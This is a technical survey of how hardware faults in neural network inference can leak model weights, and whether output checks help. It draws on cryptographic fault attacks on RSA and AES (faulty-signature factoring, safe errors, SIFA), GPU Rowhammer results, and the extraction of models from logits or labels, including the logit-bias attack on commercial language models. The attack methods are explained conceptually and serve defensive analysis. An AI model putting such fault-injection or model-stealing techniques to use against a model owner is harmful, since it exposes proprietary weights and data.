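# Information leakage from hardware faults in neural network inference, and checking outputs before release

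## Background: inference, hardware faults and what can leak

A neural network consists of a large set of learned numbers, called weights, and a program that multiplies and adds them. Inference means running that program on an input to produce an output. A fault is a physical error in memory or computation. Faults can happen by accident, as when a memory cell loses its charge or a worn circuit returns a wrong product, or someone can cause them deliberately with a pulse generator or just a hostile program on the same machine. When a fault reaches the output, the size of the resulting change depends on the numbers inside the model. A person who sees the wrong output may therefore learn something about weights that the owner meant to keep secret, and perhaps about the data.

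The natural remedy is an output check, which tests each result before release and withholds those that fail. Cryptographers have worried about leaks from faults since 1997, when Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed that faults could break a common implementation of the RSA cryptosystem (Breier and Hou, 2022, *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?*). Whether output checks also work for neural networks depends on how the information leaks. A check can withhold a wrong answer, but hiding the fact that it did so takes extra work, and it cannot stop a fault that leaks a secret without changing the answer.

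### One layer, worked by hand

In a toy image classifier that tells cats from dogs, the last layer receives two activations, 2 and 1, from the layer before. An activation is an intermediate value that the network computes from the input. The last layer's weights are 0.5 and 0.3 for "cat" and −0.4 and 0.6 for "dog". For each class, the layer multiplies each activation by the matching weight and adds the products.

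- cat: 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.3
- dog: 2 × (−0.4) + 1 × 0.6 = −0.2

These raw scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Here the powers are 3.67 and 0.82, so the probabilities are 82% for cat and 18% for dog. A production network does the same on a far larger scale, with a simple nonlinear function between layers, and a language model ends with one logit for every word fragment it could produce next. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

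The damage a fault does depends on how the chip stores these numbers. Many models, especially on small devices, use signed 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127, with a scale factor that converts them back. With a scale of 0.01, the weight 0.5 becomes 50, or 00110010 in binary. The leftmost bit is the most significant. It counts for −128, so it also sets the sign. Inverting it changes 50 to −78. The cat logit then drops from 1.3 to −1.26, the probability of "cat" falls from 82% to 26%, and the classifier outputs "dog". Inverting the rightmost bit instead changes 50 to 51. The probability stays at 82%, but anyone who can see the exact logit will notice it move from 1.30 to 1.32.

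Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, a group of bits holds the exponent, and the rest hold the fraction. The 32-bit format has 8 exponent bits and the 16-bit format has 5. Inverting a fraction bit has little effect, but inverting the top exponent bit turns a 16-bit weight of 0.5 into 32,768 and a 32-bit one into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. If every exponent bit ends up as 1, the value becomes infinity or NaN ("not a number"), and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) points out that integer formats rule out such values, because a corrupted 8-bit weight still lies between −128 and 127. An output check can easily catch a NaN, but a corrupted 8-bit weight is harder to detect because it tends to produce an answer that looks normal.

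### Accidental faults

Data-centre operators call it silent data corruption when hardware returns a wrong result without raising an alarm. Meta (2025) put the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of one per million for bit flips from soft errors, such as those caused by cosmic rays. Meta's figure is a share of devices over an unspecified period, so it doesn't give the probability of a fault per query.

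Incident rates per GPU-hour come from training, where a corrupted run costs enough money that people look for the cause. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, ran a detector on ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or roughly one incident per two million GPU-hours. Only three of the 18 showed up as visible training failures. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, cite earlier figures from Meta, where hardware failed about every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs and some 1.4% of the failures came from silent corruption. That is about one silent corruption failure per three million GPU-hours. Both rates are probably underestimates, because ByteDance's detector ran some of its checks on only a sample of operations to save time, and Meta could count only the failures that someone had traced.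 Inference uses the same kinds of chip and much the same arithmetic, so its rate may well be of the same order of magnitude, but neither ByteDance team measured an inference fleet.

An average like this hides the fact that most errors come from a few defective chips that fail repeatedly. Zheng and colleagues replayed the exact workload that had exposed each of their 23 defective GPUs, and the share of replays with an error ranged from 100% to about one in a hundred million. Whether a chip erred depended on the operation and the values it processed, which helps to explain why standard diagnostic tests missed more than 60% of these devices. 40% of the defects surfaced around a year after deployment, so passing an acceptance test is weak evidence that a chip will work correctly in its second year. In one case, Lei and colleagues repeated a faulty matrix multiplication 920,000 times and saw only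 three distinct wrong results: a value near zero, a large value with the wrong sign, and infinity. An outsider whose queries happen to run on such a chip could see related errors more than once, but couldn't control what those errors are.

The two ByteDance teams reached different conclusions about memory faults. Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as a source of errors in their cases because it is protected by error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra bits to correct one wrong bit and detect two. Lei and colleagues found one GPU whose memory flipped a single bit of a stored value without ECC correcting or reporting it. This single case doesn't show how often such faults occur, but it does mean that an assessment can't treat them as impossible.

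### Induced faults and fault models

Breier and Hou survey the main ways to cause faults deliberately. A voltage glitch briefly underpowers the chip or sends a spike down its supply line. A clock glitch gives the chip a malformed timing signal. Both usually require the attacker to have the device in hand and reach the right wire. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil induces stray currents in the circuit and works through the intact package. A laser is more precise, but the attacker normally has to remove the package first.

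Rowhammer requires no special equipment, only permission to run code on the machine. A program repeatedly reads certain rows of memory until charge leaks from cells in neighbouring rows and flips bits there. One group even caused these flips by sending packets over a high-speed network that gives direct access to memory. Software can also cause some voltage and clock faults through the power-management controls of phones and processors. Few attackers are limited by money, since Breier and Hou judged in 2022 that the necessary devices often cost less than a thousand dollars, although a conventional laser bench costs far more.

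For most purposes, analysts can ignore the physics of a fault and describe it by its effect on the data. This description is called a fault model. The table applies the common fault models to two weights of the toy classifier, 0.5 and −0.4. Where a fault model involves a single bit, the table uses the most significant bit.

| Fault model | What the fault does | Weight stored as 50 (00110010) | Weight stored as −40 (11011000) |
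|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flip | inverts a chosen bit | −78 | 88 |
| Bit-set | forces a chosen bit to 1 | −78 | no change |
| Bit-reset | forces a chosen bit to 0 | no change | 88 |
| Random byte | replaces the whole byte with an unpredictable value | anything from −128 to 127 | anything from −128 to 127 |
| Instruction skip | makes the processor omit one operation | weight intact, but its product may drop out of the sum | weight intact, but its product may drop out of the sum |

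How long a fault lasts matters as much as its shape. A transient fault, such as one that alters a value as it passes through the processor, affects one computation. A persistent fault in the stored weights corrupts every inference until the machine reloads them, which gives an attacker time to send many inputs to the same damaged model.

Real hardware faults are more varied than the table suggests. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a simulation of faults in individual logic gates of a production-class GPU, which took more than three million simulator hours. Some faults turned results into NaN, infinity or zero. Of those that flipped bits, most flipped more than one. An analysis that assumes exactly one wrong bit therefore describes a careful attacker's faults better than accidental ones.

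### Which hardware, and how real the demonstrations are

Physical attacks on neural networks have mostly targeted small chips. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) tabulate seventeen earlier works. Twelve targeted microcontrollers or similar boards, four targeted FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure), and one targeted an edge accelerator, Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, where 21% of the electromagnetic injections caused a misclassification. Little of this work concerns leakage. Fifteen of the seventeen aimed to make the network answer wrongly, and only two, from 2024 and 2026, aimed to extract the model.

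The same team also used electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller to force values inside the processor into reproducible states during inference. They had trained a network beforehand to respond to exactly that disturbance, so the fault triggered a hidden behaviour. Nothing secret leaked in the experiment, but the result makes precise fault models harder to dismiss as unrealistic.

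The usual way to cause faults in server memory is Rowhammer, which researchers have used on ordinary processors for more than a decade. In a well-known attack from 2019, flipping about 13 bits reduced an 8-bit image classifier to near-zero accuracy, but the attack was simulated, according to the overview by Breier and colleagues. Hommes and colleagues cite later work that carried out such attacks end to end on real machines.

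*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) later reported the first Rowhammer flips on a discrete GPU, an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card. The attack produced eight flips across four memory banks, with ECC switched off. One flip in the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by between 56% and 80%. The attacker is a user without special privileges who shares the GPU with the victim in time slices, which some cloud tools support.

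Within about a year, flips were no longer scarce. The attacks GPUBreach, GeForge and GDDRHammer used somewhat more of them to gain control of the whole system. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then measured between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards with ECC off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer and up to 550,000 for a leading attack on the DDR4 memory of ordinary computers. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable double error an hour, each of which disables the GPU until someone resets it. Triple errors could go undetected. NVIDIA recommends ECC as the main defence against Rowhammer, but the team showed that an attacker could still gain full privileges on the machine with ECC on.

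ECC's behavior in that work matters more for leakage than the flip counts do. When ECC repairs a bit, the GPU increments a counter that any ordinary user process can read, and when ECC finds a double error, every running job stops. ECC is therefore already a kind of check whose reactions an outsider can watch. An attacker who has gained full privileges could copy the weights directly, which no output check could prevent.

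All of these deliberate flips occurred in GDDR6, the memory used in workstation cards. NVIDIA's A100 and H100, which data centres use for large models, have a stacked type called HBM instead. In 2025 the GPUHammer team knew of no Rowhammer study on recent versions of HBM, so the risk for the biggest deployments is unknown.

For any result in this field, it is useful to know whether the researchers caused the fault in hardware or simulated it. In a simulation, they edit the bits in software and run the network. This shows what a given fault would do, but not whether anyone could cause it. A 2021 sign-bit attack that recovered weights almost exactly was simulated in this way.

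*The Weight of a Bit* falls in between, because it used physical faults but ran inference normally. Breier and colleagues took four image classifiers, each with a thousand classes, and stored each in four number formats (32-bit and 16-bit floating point, and 8-bit and 4-bit integers). They loaded the weights into a memory chip four megabytes at a time, fired a single electromagnetic pulse at the chip, and read the damaged weights back. They then put these weights into the model and had it classify 4,096 images on a separate, healthy GPU. Repeating this for every chunk gave 352 damaged models. The table shows the share of images that some of these models classified correctly. Random guessing would score 0.1%.

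| Model and format | Undamaged | Damage in early layers | Damage in middle layers | Damage in last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% |
| ResNet-34, 8-bit integer | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.05% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11, 16-bit float | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
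| VGG-11, 32-bit float | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |

Each pulse corrupted 6% to 7.5% of the bits, or at least two million, in every format, but the effect depended on what those bits represented. In the 32-bit models, an average of 1.27% of the weights in a damaged chunk became NaN, which was enough to make the models fail. The authors conclude that 8-bit integers offer the best compromise between accuracy and resistance to faults. That seems right among these four formats, but the prominent VGG-11 result depends heavily on one layer of about 98 megabytes. A four-megabyte window covers 4% of that layer, and the authors estimate that each pulse altered only about 0.6% of its weights. Damage to the early layers ruined every model in the table.

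Breier and colleagues measured accuracy and did not try to recover weights, and a pulse that corrupts two million bits at once is much too imprecise for attacks that work on one bit at a time. Still, the pattern of damaged addresses stayed the same across days and power cycles, which would help an attacker who wants to repeat a fault. The VGG-11 row also shows that watching for bad answers can miss faults, since that model scored as well as before despite having many wrong weights.

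### What an assessor writes down first

Whether a particular deployment leaks depends on what is secret, what the attacker can fault, and what the attacker can observe. Writing these down before reading any attack paper saves a lot of argument.

The main secret in a proprietary model is its weights. Even partial knowledge of them helps an attacker train a copy, called a substitute model. If the weights are public, the remaining concern is that faults could leak the training data or other users' inputs.

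Attackers differ widely in their ability to cause faults. The owner of a smart camera can open it and fire pulses at it for weeks. A tenant on a shared GPU may be able to cause faults by hammering its memory. A customer who only sends queries over the internet normally can't cause faults and has to wait for accidental ones. These occur roughly once per two million GPU-hours, and the customer can't choose which bit is affected or when, so they are a poor basis for an attack unless the queries keep reaching the same defective chip. The entry should also state the fault model, including whether the fault persists.

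Exact logits reveal far more than a single label or a line of generated text. The list of what an outsider can observe also has to include failure signals, which are any noticeable signs that a check has failed, such as a refusal, a delay, a restart or an increase in a counter.

Information can leak by three routes. One is the content of a corrupted output, which an attacker can compare with the correct output to infer the weight behind the difference. Output checks are meant to block this route by withholding corrupted outputs, so the attacker has nothing to compare.

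Information can also leak through the fact that an error occurred. Forcing the top bit of a weight to 1 changes a positive weight but not a negative one, so a refusal to release the output right after the fault can reveal the weight's sign, even if the attacker never sees a wrong answer. In this case, a check may help the attacker by revealing an error that would otherwise have been hard to see.

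Finally, some hardware faults can leak information without affecting the output. An attacker can use Rowhammer to read memory as well as corrupt it, because whether a cell flips depends partly on the data in adjacent rows. By watching for flips in their own memory, the attacker can infer model weights stored in those rows, while the model's answers remain correct and pass every check.

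## How cryptography came to check results before releasing them

Cryptographers dealt with leaks from wrong outputs, and then with leaks from merely knowing that an error had occurred, years before anyone studied either in neural networks. They also tried most of the obvious defences, several of which failed.

### How one wrong signature gives away an RSA key

RSA lets the owner of a secret key sign messages so that anyone can verify them. The owner picks two large secret primes and publishes their product, N, along with an exponent, e. To sign a message, written as a number, the owner raises it to a secret power, d, and keeps the remainder after dividing by N (written "mod N"). Anyone can verify the signature by raising it to the power e, mod N, and checking that the result matches the message. Anyone who can factor N into its two primes can calculate d and sign any message.

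With the tiny primes 5 and 11, N is 55, and the exponents can be e = 3 and d = 27. The signature on the message 2 is 2²⁷ mod 55, which is 18. To check it, a verifier cubes 18 to get 5,832 and divides by 55, which leaves a remainder of 2, the original message.

Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes signing slow. Most implementations therefore compute the signature in two halves, one modulo each prime, and join them with a formula from the Chinese remainder theorem (CRT). This is about four times as fast. In the example, the half modulo 5 is 3 and the half modulo 11 is 7. The signature is 18, the only number below 55 that leaves both remainders.

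Suppose a fault changes the half modulo 11 from 7 to 8. The half modulo 5 is still 3, and the device combines the two into the signature 8. The attack in *On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 1997) subtracts this from the correct signature on the same message, which gives 18 − 8 = 10. The greatest common divisor of 10 and 55 is 5, one of the secret primes. The difference is a multiple of 5 because both signatures leave the same remainder when divided by 5, but it isn't a multiple of 11 because their remainders differ when divided by 11.

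Arjen Lenstra noticed in a September 1996 memo that the attacker needs only one wrong signature on a known message, not the correct signature as well. Cubing the wrong signature and subtracting the message gives 8³ − 2 = 510, and the greatest common divisor of 510 and 55 is again 5. Finding a greatest common divisor is quick even for very large numbers.

The expanded journal version, *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 2001), stresses that the attack works with any error, or any number of errors, as long as they all fall in one half of the computation. The errors can be accidental. If a certificate authority's computer made a single mistake while signing a certificate, whoever received that certificate could extract the authority's private key. Attacks on other schemes needed more errors. With 1,024-bit numbers, recovering the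 key took about 1,000 wrong signatures for RSA computed in one piece, and about 10,000 faulty runs for the Schnorr identification protocol. These results were theoretical at the time, and the three authors knew of no published experiment on a physical device.

### Verifying before release

The device can prevent this attack by verifying each signature before releasing it. Cubing the wrong signature, 8, gives 512, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 55. This doesn't match the message, 2, so the device withholds the signature and the attacker never sees it.

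With e = 3, this check takes two multiplications, while computing a 1,024-bit signature in one piece takes more than a thousand. The check is also exact, and it doesn't repeat the calculation that may have gone wrong. Few systems have such a convenient check. Boneh and colleagues note that verification seems to require a lot of computation for DSS, another signature standard, and even RSA verification becomes less attractive when e is large.

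For large e, the device can use a trick due to Adi Shamir. It picks a small random number r, of perhaps 32 bits, and computes one half modulo p × r and the other modulo q × r, where p and q are the secret primes. The two halves should be equal modulo r. An error in either half will almost certainly make them differ, and the check adds negligible computation. It doesn't cover the step that joins the halves, so that step needs its own protection.

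Designing such internal checks proved error-prone. Rauzy and Guilley (2014), in *Formal Analysis of CRT-RSA Vigilant's Countermeasure Against the BellCoRe Attack*, used formal methods to examine one published scheme for protecting RSA signatures computed in halves. They found that the original version was broken, but less badly than earlier critics had believed.

The 2001 paper also describes a case that no check on the final computation can catch. In the Fiat–Shamir protocol, a smart card proves that it holds a secret without disclosing it. The card picks a random number, sends out its square, and waits for a challenge. If a fault flips a bit of the stored random number during the wait, the card computes its answer correctly but from a corrupted value, and the answer leaks part of the secret. About ten such faults expose all of it. Repeating the final computation would give the same answer,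 so the paper recommends protecting the stored value itself with error-detecting bits.

### Safe errors

Withholding wrong results only protects against attacks that use the content of those results. Yen and Joye (2000), in *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis*, described an attack in which the attacker only needs to know whether the device produced a correct answer after a fault. The attacker can learn this even if the device checks its results, because it withholds only the wrong ones.

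For example, the small RSA key's secret exponent, 27, is 11011 in binary. A simple device computes the signature by reading these bits from right to left. It squares a number at every step, and multiplies it into a running result only when the bit is 1. Anyone who measures the device's power consumption might see which steps include a multiplication and read off the key. A natural defence is to multiply at every step and discard the product when the bit is 0.

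An attacker who can disturb one multiplication at a time now asks for the signature on 2 five times.

| Multiplication disturbed | Bit of the key | What the device does | What the attacker concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | withholds the wrong signature | product used, bit is 1 |
| second | 1 | withholds the wrong signature | product used, bit is 1 |
| third | 0 | releases the correct signature, 18 | product discarded, bit is 0 |
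| fourth | 1 | withholds the wrong signature | product used, bit is 1 |
| fifth | 1 | withholds the wrong signature | product used, bit is 1 |

An attacker can recover the whole key from five faults, even though the device never releases a wrong signature. "Safe error" refers to the third case, where the fault hits a value that no longer matters.

*A Countermeasure Against One Physical Cryptanalysis May Benefit Another Attack* (Yen, Kim and colleagues, 2001) introduced the variant that disturbs a computation in this way, and used it to attack a defence against power measurement. Yen and Joye's original attack corrupted a value in memory instead, which required more precise timing and placement. Both versions leak information because a secret determines whether the corrupted value is used.

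### Faults that happen to change nothing

Safe errors rely on the structure of the program, but Christophe Clavier found that ordinary data can also keep a fault from changing the result. He attacked DES, an older cipher with a 56-bit key, using a fault that forced the output of a chosen XOR operation to zero. XOR compares two strings of bits and returns 0 wherever they match. If the encryption comes out right despite the fault, the attacker learns that the true output of that XOR was already zero, or a value that gives the same final result as zero.

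Clavier, in *Secret External Encodings Do not Prevent Transient Fault Analysis* (2007), combined such observations to narrow down the key. A random value on an 8-bit processor is zero only once in 256 tries, so the attack needs many faults. In his simulations, 50,000 faults reduced the 2⁵⁶ possible keys to a median of about 16,000, and 100,000 faults reduced them to about 100. The attacker only needs to know whether two outputs of the DES computation are the same, not what its inputs or outputs are.

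A common defence for ciphers is to encrypt twice and release the result only if both runs agree. Clavier pointed out that this makes his attack slightly easier, because the attacker no longer has to request a clean encryption for comparison. The device does the comparison itself, and the attacker learns the outcome from whether it releases a result.

His attack still needed a fault that reliably forces a value to zero, which is hard to achieve. In 2018, Dobraunig, Eichlseder and colleagues removed that requirement in *SIFA*. SIFA, short for statistical ineffective fault attack, works with any fault that leaves some values unchanged more often than others. One of their examples is a fault that turns a 1 into a 0 three times out of four, but turns a 0 into a 1 only half the time. An attacker might aim this fault at one internal bit that is normally 0 or 1 equally often, over 800 encryptions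 of random inputs.

| True value of the bit | Encryptions | Bit changes, device withholds the result | Bit survives, device releases the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 400 | 300 | 100 |

All 300 released results are correct, but the internal bit was 0 in two thirds of them because the check filtered out more of the results where it was 1.

The attacker can't see this bit because it sits inside the cipher, shortly before the end. So they guess the part of the key that the last steps use, undo those steps for each released result, and count how often the bit is 0 and how often it is 1. The right guess gives a split of 200 to 100, while wrong guesses scramble the values and give a split near 150 to 150. The guess with the most uneven split is probably the right one, so the attacker doesn't need to know which value the fault favors.

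How many faulted runs this takes depends on three quantities, and the number is proportional to

1 / (π × σ² × C).

Here π is the share of faulted runs that still give a correct result, which is 300/800 in the example, and σ is the chance that the fault hit the intended step. C measures how uneven the surviving values are. Because it adds up squared deviations, halving the bias quadruples the attacker's work. Two idealised kinds of fault would defeat the attack. A fault that always inverts the bit leaves no correct results to collect, and one that replaces the value completely at random leaves every value unchanged equally often, so the surviving values show no bias. The paper's experiments suggest that a designer shouldn't count on real faults matching either ideal.

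SIFA was tested on AES, the standard modern cipher, with every encryption run twice and the two results compared. Each attack in the table recovered 4 of the 16 bytes in a round key.

| AES implementation, run twice and compared | Correct results needed | Faulted encryptions |
|---|---|---|
| Software on an 8-bit chip | 220 | about 1,000 |
| Software on another 8-bit chip | 5 | about 1,300 |
| Software on a 32-bit chip | 22,000 | about 130,000 |
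| Dedicated AES circuit | 550 | about 800 |

Collecting the data took between a minute and two hours with inexpensive equipment. Faults behaved differently on the two 8-bit chips. On one of them, only about one result in 256 survived, but the bias was so strong that five surviving results were enough. The table leaves out some preparation, in which the team tuned the fault on an unprotected version of the program. They say an attacker without such a version would need much longer.

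Running the encryption three times and taking the majority result defeats a single fault, because the two correct results still agree. An attacker who can place two faults within the same set of three encryptions can defeat this protection. Clavier had suggested limiting the number of failed checks a device will tolerate, which would work if the count were reliable. According to Dobraunig and colleagues, an attacker can often detect the device updating a simple counter and cut the power before the new count is saved. They also note that accidental errors may disable devices in normal use.

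Masking, which splits each secret value into random shares, looked more promising. Clavier thought it would stop his attack as long as the attacker could inject only one fault per run. But Dobraunig, Eichlseder and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical Ineffective Fault Attacks on Masked AES with Fault Countermeasures*, broke AES protected by both masking and a check, with one fault per encryption. The attack works because one fault can reveal something about several shares at once, according to an explanation by TU Graz, where most of the team worked. Daemen, Dobraunig and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting against Statistical Ineffective Fault Attacks*, designed circuits that resist single-fault SIFA with little more overhead than masking plus duplication. Their method for arbitrary circuits checks at many points inside the computation, which can add more overhead.

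### Scrambling the result instead of withholding it

Infective countermeasures are meant to avoid visibly refusing to return a result. The device always returns an output, but if a fault has occurred, the program spreads the error until the output is useless to an attacker. This design also removes the final comparison, which a second fault could skip.

In a scheme that Tupsamudre and colleagues published in 2014, the device computes AES twice, one round at a time, and inserts dummy rounds at random points. The dummy rounds work on a random block unrelated to the secret key. If the two real computations ever differ, the program overwrites the result with that block, so the attacker receives random numbers.

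But anyone who can submit the same input again will notice the scrambling. Dobraunig and colleagues encrypted each input once with a fault and once without. When the two outputs matched, the fault had changed nothing, and they kept the result for SIFA. The dummy rounds made it harder for them to hit the right moment. They succeeded 44% of the time with 11 dummy rounds and 11% with 66. The number of faulted encryptions rose from 6,500 to 46,000, which is still practical. The 66 dummy rounds also quadrupled the number of rounds the device had to compute.

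Even the security proofs had large exceptions. Patranabis, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2015), in *Fault Tolerant Infective Countermeasure for AES*, proved one such scheme secure against attacks that compare correct and faulty outputs, provided the attacker never skips an instruction or changes the order of execution. They then found weaknesses that an attacker could exploit by doing those things, and proposed a repair. Dobraunig and colleagues expected SIFA to work on the repaired version too, though they didn't test it. Baksi, Saha and Sarkar (2019), in *To Infect Or Not To Infect*, observed that quite a few infective schemes had been "broken promptly" and that many lacked a proper security analysis.

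### What carries over to neural networks

The fast RSA check doesn't work for neural networks. Anyone can test an RSA signature, because the message determines what verification should return. But when the damaged toy classifier puts "cat" at 26%, the operator can't tell from that number that it should have been 82%. The operator has to run the network again or test parts of the arithmetic for consistency, much as Shamir's trick does for RSA.

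AES is therefore the closer comparison, since engineers who build it into devices often protect it by running the encryption twice and comparing the results. Two correct runs of AES agree to the last bit, but two correct runs of a large network may differ. An operator comparing network runs therefore has to allow for some normal variation, and can miss errors small enough to fall within it.

Anyone can verify an RSA signature, so when a failed check leads to a refusal, the attacker learns nothing that the wrong signature wouldn't have shown. A neural network's output has no such public test, so a refusal can reveal an error that a user who sees only the label "cat" would have missed. An attacker who can see exact logits and repeat the same input learns less from a refusal, because they could have spotted the change anyway.

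The RSA attack has no close equivalent in neural networks. One wrong signature reveals the whole key because of a relation between the two primes, but no such relation connects one wrong network output to all the network's weights. A single accidental fault is therefore a much smaller worry for a model owner than for a certificate authority.

Safe errors and Clavier's attack transfer more directly. A weight stays the same from one query to the next, so whether a fault changes it can reveal one of its bits without any statistics. But the change can be hard to detect. Changing one internal bit of a cipher normally scrambles much of the output, while a network can give the same label even with a wrong weight, so an unchanged label is weaker evidence than an unchanged ciphertext that the fault left the value unchanged.

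SIFA is harder to apply to neural networks. Its filtering effect would occur in any computation where a fault leaves some values unchanged more often than others, including a network's activations. But the attack also requires the internal values to be evenly distributed before the fault, and a way to work backwards to them from the output by guessing a small part of the secret. Activations are rarely evenly distributed, and most networks discard information at each layer. An attacker would need a different statistical test, perhaps one that compares the same inputs with and without the fault.

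Neural network inference has almost the same problem as Fiat–Shamir. If a persistent fault has damaged a stored weight, two runs that read the same memory will produce the same wrong answer, and comparing them will not detect the fault. Boneh and colleagues recommended error-detecting bits for stored values. GPUs provide these through ECC, though its readable repair counter also signals that a fault has occurred.

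## Learning weights from outputs, correct and corrupted

An output check can prevent only the additional leakage from wrong answers, and correct answers can already reveal a lot about a network's weights. In 2024 researchers worked out the last layer of two commercial language models from ordinary queries, and in 2026 cryptographers copied very small networks in full from class labels alone. Faults help an attacker because they change one weight at a time, so the attacker can work out that weight with simple arithmetic instead of solving a hard problem involving the whole network.

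### What correct scores reveal

Suppose the toy classifier has a third class, "rabbit", with weights 0.1 and 0.9. These are its logits for three pairs of activations.

| Activations | cat | dog | rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1.3 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The rabbit logit is always the sum of the other two. Different weights would give a different relation, but there would always be one, because three logits computed from two activations can't vary independently. An outsider who sees enough logits can find the relation and conclude that the last layer receives only two activations.

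A language model computes tens of thousands of logits from a few thousand activations, the number of which is called its hidden width. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) collected logits for many prompts and counted how many independent directions they contained. For less than $20, they found the hidden widths of two older OpenAI models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), and recovered each model's final layer up to a change of coordinates. They therefore knew which combinations of logits the layer could produce, but not how the model's own activations mapped to them. They also found the hidden width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

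OpenAI's interface displayed only the few highest scores, but it let customers add a bias to the logit of any word fragment. The team used the bias to raise other fragments' scores until they were displayed, and so reconstructed all the logits. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to make this harder. A check for faults would not have stopped the attack, because every answer it used was correct.

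### What labels alone reveal

Many services return only a label, but labels can also leak information about the weights. Suppose users of the original two-class toy model could set its two activations directly. They hold the second at 1 and vary the first. When the first is 0, the label is "dog", and when it is 1, the label is "cat", so the two logits tie somewhere in between. Halving the interval twenty times locates the tie to within a millionth, at 0.333. The cat weight minus the dog weight is 0.9 for the first activation and −0.3 for the second, and the position of the tie reveals the ratio between these two differences. It doesn't reveal their size, because doubling every weight leaves every label unchanged, but a copy doesn't need the size if it only has to give the right labels.

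Deeper networks are harder to recover because of the nonlinear step between layers. In the networks these attacks target, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a function called ReLU. The inputs at which two classes tie form a surface of flat pieces, which bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. An attacker can trace this surface by changing the input slightly and watching when the label changes. Several bends caused by the same neuron determine its weights except for their overall size and sign. The next layer can compensate for the size, but the sign matters because it determines which side of the bend the neuron is active on. Once the attacker has recovered the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and attack the second layer in the same way.

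Recovering the signs was a major obstacle until recently. An earlier method moved along the surface from each bend to measure how soon later layers reacted, and needed hundreds of bends per neuron. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, instead compare the directions of the two flat pieces that meet at each bend, which takes no extra queries. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, their method got 506 of 510 signs right from 50 bends per neuron, while the earlier method got 337. Both methods were given exact values for everything except the signs, so the test covered only sign recovery, not a complete attack.

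For the complete attack, Ito and colleagues used much smaller networks, with 784 inputs and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained to classify images of digits or clothes. They recovered every neuron except those active on at most 1% of random inputs. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of test inputs. Those inputs were random noise, so agreement on real images could differ.

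In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) addressed another bottleneck, sorting the bends by the neuron that caused them. Their method sorted 2,000 bends in about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the earlier method. They also extended extraction from labels to a common type of convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights across the whole image. Their main target was LeNet-5, a 1990s network for recognizing handwritten digits.

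| Attack from labels alone | Target | What it recovered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ito and colleagues | 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 16 | all neurons except nearly inactive ones | 5.3 billion |
| Ito and colleagues | 784 inputs, six hidden layers of 16 | all neurons except nearly inactive ones | 106 billion |
| Chen and colleagues | LeNet-5 | both convolutional layers | 2.1 billion |
| Chen and colleagues | 64 inputs, four hidden layers of 64 | two layers and 26 neurons of the third, without signs | up to 4.9 billion per layer |

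The networks in the first two rows have about 14,000 weights each, so the attack took roughly 400,000 queries per weight for the shallower one and 7.5 million for the deeper one. At a thousand queries a second, attacking the deeper one would take more than three years. Chen and colleagues also tried a network with 3,072 inputs and layers of 256 neurons, but they used inside access to that model to find the bends.

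These attacks depend on conditions that a commercial deployment may not meet. The attacker must be able to submit any numbers as input and change them by tiny amounts, and the model must compute with high precision. A language model accepts only words or pieces of words, so an attacker can't make such small changes to its input. None of the results in the table concerns a transformer, the design behind today's language models. A rate limit would also stop an attack that takes billions of queries, unless the attacker owns the device.

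Keeping the architecture secret seems to be a weak defence. Most earlier attacks assumed that the attacker knew the number of layers and their widths. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption for fully connected networks with visible logits. The method tries one layer width after another and checks how the attack behaves. If the guess is too large, for example, the weights recovered for the next layer end in a run of zeros, one for each neuron that doesn't exist. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does the same for convolutional networks, from either logits or labels, and reports recovering the architecture of every model tested.

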